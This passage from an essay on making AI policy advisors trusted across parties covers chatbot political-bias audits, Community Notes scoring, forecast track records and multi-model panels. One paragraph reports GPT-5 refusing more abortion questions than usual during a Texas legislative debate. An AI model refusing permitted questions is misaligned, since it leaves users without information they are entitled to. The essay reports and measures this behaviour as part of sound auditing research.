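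An independent reviewer could still be irrelevant. The CBO kept its role partly because budget rules made Congress need its estimates. Congress could similarly bar agencies from citing an AI estimate in a regulation until the reviewer had published a report on the system. The reviewer would have to work fast, because companies replace their models every few months and a slow report would describe a system no longer in use. No country seems to have created such a body, so the case for it rests on the history of human institutions.

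### How companies audit their own chatbots

A bias audit scores a chatbot's answers to political questions for slant. People who trust a good score have less reason to blame bias for an answer they dislike. OpenAI's and Anthropic's audits of their own models measure different things.

In OpenAI's test of about 500 prompts, one of the company's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

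- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

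This is hard to reconcile with The Washington Post's test, in which a later OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Most ChatGPT responses aren't about politics, but that explains only a little of the difference. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT is similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.2% of the political ones, which is still tiny. The difference must come mainly from the tests' different definitions of bias and ways of asking questions.

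Anthropic tests Claude for political bias with pairs of opposing requests, such as one that favors Democratic health policy and one that favors Republican health policy. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and a pair counted as even-handed if both answers were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handedness |
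|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude's score has since risen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic gave its latest models 99% in October 2026. The site could not find out how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or what graded them. In the site's own test, two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, a sample too small to distinguish 99% from 94%.

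A chatbot can score high and still seem slanted to readers. Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but at about the same time, readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study placed it furthest to the left. Both results can be right, because a chatbot might write equally good essays for either side on request but lean one way when someone simply asks it about the death penalty.

### User panels and outside auditors

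Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. A model may fail to recognize a bias it acquired in training, and even an accurate self-assessment would persuade few people. He compares self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

Anthropic tried to address part of this problem by using GPT-5 as a second grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they both miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

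Hall's alternative is a public panel like the one he, Westwood and Grimmer used in their study. Nobody can accuse such a panel of sharing the company's interests, but it could penalize a chatbot for accurate answers that one party dislikes.

Outside researchers can avoid this by changing only the political label on a piece of evidence and checking whether a model judges it differently. Rozado and Tetlock call this a turnabout test in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, and have run it on 30 models. In some tasks, the models judged items such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs while the researchers varied the politics of the person associated with each one. The models slightly favored the left, and more capable models did so less. In other tasks, the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked.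 The models favored the left more in these tasks, and more capable models were no less biased. This is a serious problem for an AI policy advisor, whose main job is to weigh such evidence. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Rozado and Tetlock also propose a formula for separating bias from a justified preference:

bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

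Epistemic integrity is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model handles evidence. A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 would have a bias score of 0.30 if its integrity were 0.5, but only 0.06 if its integrity were 0.9. Higher integrity lowers the bias score on the reasoning that a model that handles evidence well may favor one side because the evidence does. A party that disliked the result would probably attack the integrity score, since the bias score depends so heavily on it.

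Audits usually test a chatbot without a user's history, but many people have accounts that remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states, who asked election questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasized. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The shift is far smaller than those Törnberg and Schimmel found when they told models a user's politics directly, so ordinary personalization may be a much milder problem than their study suggests.

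An audit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe AI Watchman, their system for asking chatbots the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion than usual, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't show what caused the change, but an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it.

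Outside auditors can also be accused of political bias. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) named three groups that were helping the company review how its models handled free expression and political conversations. Eleven days later, the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, published Lucas's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (2026), whose headline called the groups "Flush With Left-Leaning Cash". The article itself reported that one of the groups was a center-right think tank with large conservative donors, and that another had received grants from libertarian and free-market organizations. Choosing auditors from across the political spectrum did not prevent the accusation. A company might do better to let each party name an auditor and have both run the same test, because critics would find it harder to dismiss a result that their own party's auditor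 had confirmed.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Cross-party approval avoids the need for a trusted auditor. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, whose algorithm doesn't ask users which party they support. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, by fitting an equation to all the ratings at once:

rating = constant + user term + note term + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

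A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The constant is a baseline for all ratings, and the user term is higher for people who rate generously. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the user and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is how helpful people find the note after the algorithm adjusts for their generosity and politics. X shows a note if its note term reaches a threshold, usually about 0.4, and it meets some other conditions.

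For a simple example, set the constant at 0.4 and every user term at zero. Left-leaning users have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning users +1. Two notes each get ratings from 180 people on the left and 20 on the right:

- Everyone on the left finds Note A helpful, and nobody on the right does. For the left, 1 = 0.4 + note term − note's viewpoint. For the right, 0 = 0.4 + note term + note's viewpoint. The solution is a note term of 0.10 and a viewpoint of −0.5.
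- On each side, 85% find Note B helpful. The note's viewpoint is therefore 0, and its note term is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45.

Note A has 180 helpful ratings and Note B has 170, but X would show only Note B. The real algorithm also penalizes large terms, so a few favorable ratings are not enough to get a note published.

This rule should reduce suspicion of slant, because a note can appear only if people who often disagree with each other support it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) cites research in which community fact-checks improved users' trust compared with professional ones. The rule also doesn't force the number of notes to be equal for both parties, and Republicans' posts have received more.

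Having people on both sides check notes keeps coverage low. X has published fewer than one in ten of the notes its users have written, and many of the published notes appeared after most people had seen the post. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that when a post received both a Grok reply and a helpful note, Grok's reply usually came first. But Grok's replies were not checked by people on both sides, and they rarely reached anyone besides the person who had asked.

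AI can speed up the writing of Community Notes. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, notes that bots have begun to write them, though people still have to approve them. It suggests that AI could also predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that these could appear before enough people had rated them. Readers would have to trust the prediction, at least until the ratings arrived.

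Speed would not help if the parties never agreed. In July 2025, 80% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected the new tax and spending law to increase the deficit. If people rated an answer saying so as helpful only when they already believed it, its note term in the example above would be (0.80 + 0.22) / 2 − 0.4 = 0.11, and the rule would hide the answer even though it matched the CBO's projection. An advisor that needed both parties' approval for every answer could not answer the questions where they most need an arbiter, or would learn to give answers vague enough for both to accept.

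Cross-party approval is more promising for choices an advisor makes once and uses many times. People from both sides could rate its list of sources, its explanation of how it estimates job losses, or its summary of each side's case. They would have time to agree, and the advisor could then answer individual questions immediately.

### Public track records of forecasts

By publishing dated forecasts, an advisor can show without anyone's approval that it deserves trust. The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an advisor gives an 80% chance that next year's deficit will exceed $2 trillion, and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The calculation is the same whichever party benefits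 from the result.

The record could also reveal a partisan slant. If the advisor gave an average probability of 40% to outcomes that Republicans hoped for, and 55% of them happened, it was too pessimistic about Republican policies. A similar error about outcomes that Democrats hoped for would suggest general pessimism instead.

Proof of accuracy can greatly increase trust. After three verdicts in a row for the left, Ray, the right-leaning voter from the earlier example, put the probability that the arbiter was honest at 0.16. If events had proved all three verdicts correct, he would have put it at 0.89, after weighing an honest arbiter (0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.583) against a left-leaning one (0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.073). He would still have had some doubt because an arbiter that always favored the left would also have been correct all three times. If one of the three correct verdicts had favored the right,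 the probability would have reached 0.98.

Jones and colleagues' experiment and the National Weather Service's popularity with both parties suggest that feedback of this kind works. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects forecasting tools to spread partly because they can build an impressive, easily understood record. Forethought says there are already prototypes of a related tool that scores public figures on their past claims. But no AI advisor seems to have a long public record on policy questions that both parties follow.

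As with the CBO, nobody can directly check an advisor's estimate of what a bill will cost, so its track record would have to consist of simpler forecasts, such as next year's revenue. An AI model would also be replaced before anyone could check its ten-year forecasts. As a partial solution, Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date and testing them on what happened next. Researchers could then score a forecasting method on decades of past events instead of waiting for new ones.

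A good record could also lead people to trust an advisor too much. An advisor that predicts monthly unemployment well may be poor at predicting the effects of a new health system, but people may rely on it for both. Forethought warns that a tool that wins trust early may be hard to displace, even after better ones appear. An advisor should therefore be scored separately on each subject, and it should flag questions unlike any it has been scored on.

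### Agreement on a method before the answers

The parties could also agree on a method before either knows which side it will help, as Finnveden recommends in a veil-of-ignorance argument. For a minimum wage bill, their staffs might agree on which studies count, which AI system will weigh them and how it should report uncertainty, all before running it. This should limit motivated reasoning, because people can't choose a method for its conclusions before they know what those will be.

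AI makes it easy for a party to learn which method favors it before agreeing to one. Before the negotiation, a party can ask a chatbot about the minimum wage, try ten other methods, and propose the one whose answer it likes best. This is harder when the answer depends on data nobody has yet, such as the results of a wage experiment that will finish next year. The parties could also agree on general rules for all bills, since neither can foresee every bill that Congress will consider.

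Parties may still abandon an agreed method once they see its results. According to one CBO director, congressional Republicans rejected the dynamic estimates they had long asked for. In 2025, Senate Republicans replaced the usual baseline. Neither case involved a formal agreement with Democrats, but both show how readily a party can reject a method when it dislikes the results.

Whether a party rejects an unwelcome estimate should depend on how long it expects to need the method behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rejecting the estimate spares the party 10 units of embarrassment but means losing the method, which is worth 2 units a year because the other party can't dismiss its estimates. The party then does better to accept the estimate only if it expects to use the method for more than five years, so a party that cares only about this year's bill would reject it. This reasoning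 helps explain why budget rules that apply year after year hold up better than a one-time promise.

Asking the advisor many questions at once would also help, because a single question is bound to leave a losing side with a reason to reject the advisor. If the advisor answered ten questions and each answer had an 80% chance of favoring the left, the chance that all ten did would be only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The right would probably have at least one answer it wanted to keep, and would look inconsistent if it accepted that answer and rejected the rest.

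The Dutch budget institute's work on election manifestos comes close to this, though parties can decline to take part. No opposing parties seem to have made such an agreement about an AI system.

### Several advisors at once

A panel of AI advisors could be set up without the parties agreeing first. A public website could put the same question to systems from several companies, then report how many agreed and where they differed. Voters who distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman would not have to rely on either man's company alone, and if Grok and ChatGPT gave the same answer, it would be hard to blame that answer on one owner's politics.

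How much agreement between AI advisors counts as evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. If three advisors are each right on 90% of true-or-false questions and their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly correct. But the advisors may have learned from the same misleading sources. If that makes all three wrong together on 8% of questions, and their other errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 91.5% of the time, barely more often than a single advisor's answer.

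Current chatbots probably share many of their mistakes, since companies train them on much of the same text. They also tend to share a political lean. American readers saw a left lean in nearly every major model, and *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a test that placed every chatbot it covered at the center or left of center of Danish politics. A conservative could therefore reasonably give little weight to chatbots agreeing with one another. Adding a conservative-branded chatbot might not help, because some, like Truth Social's, run on another company's system.

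Researchers already use small panels of AI models. The Algorithms+Elections Project had models from Anthropic and OpenAI grade ChatGPT's answers separately, without being told which answers were personalized. But nobody seems to have tested whether voters trust a panel more than a single chatbot. A simple experiment could show some people an unwelcome verdict from one system and others the same verdict from five, and tell some of the second group that all five systems learned from similar sources.

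A panel might be most useful when its members disagree. If three systems estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate about a million jobs and two estimate almost none, the website could show which studies each relied on. Ray and Lena, the left-leaning voter, would then have a specific disagreement to examine. Politicians would still quote whichever estimate suited them, as they already do with human forecasters, but anyone who checked the website would see the estimates the politicians had left out.
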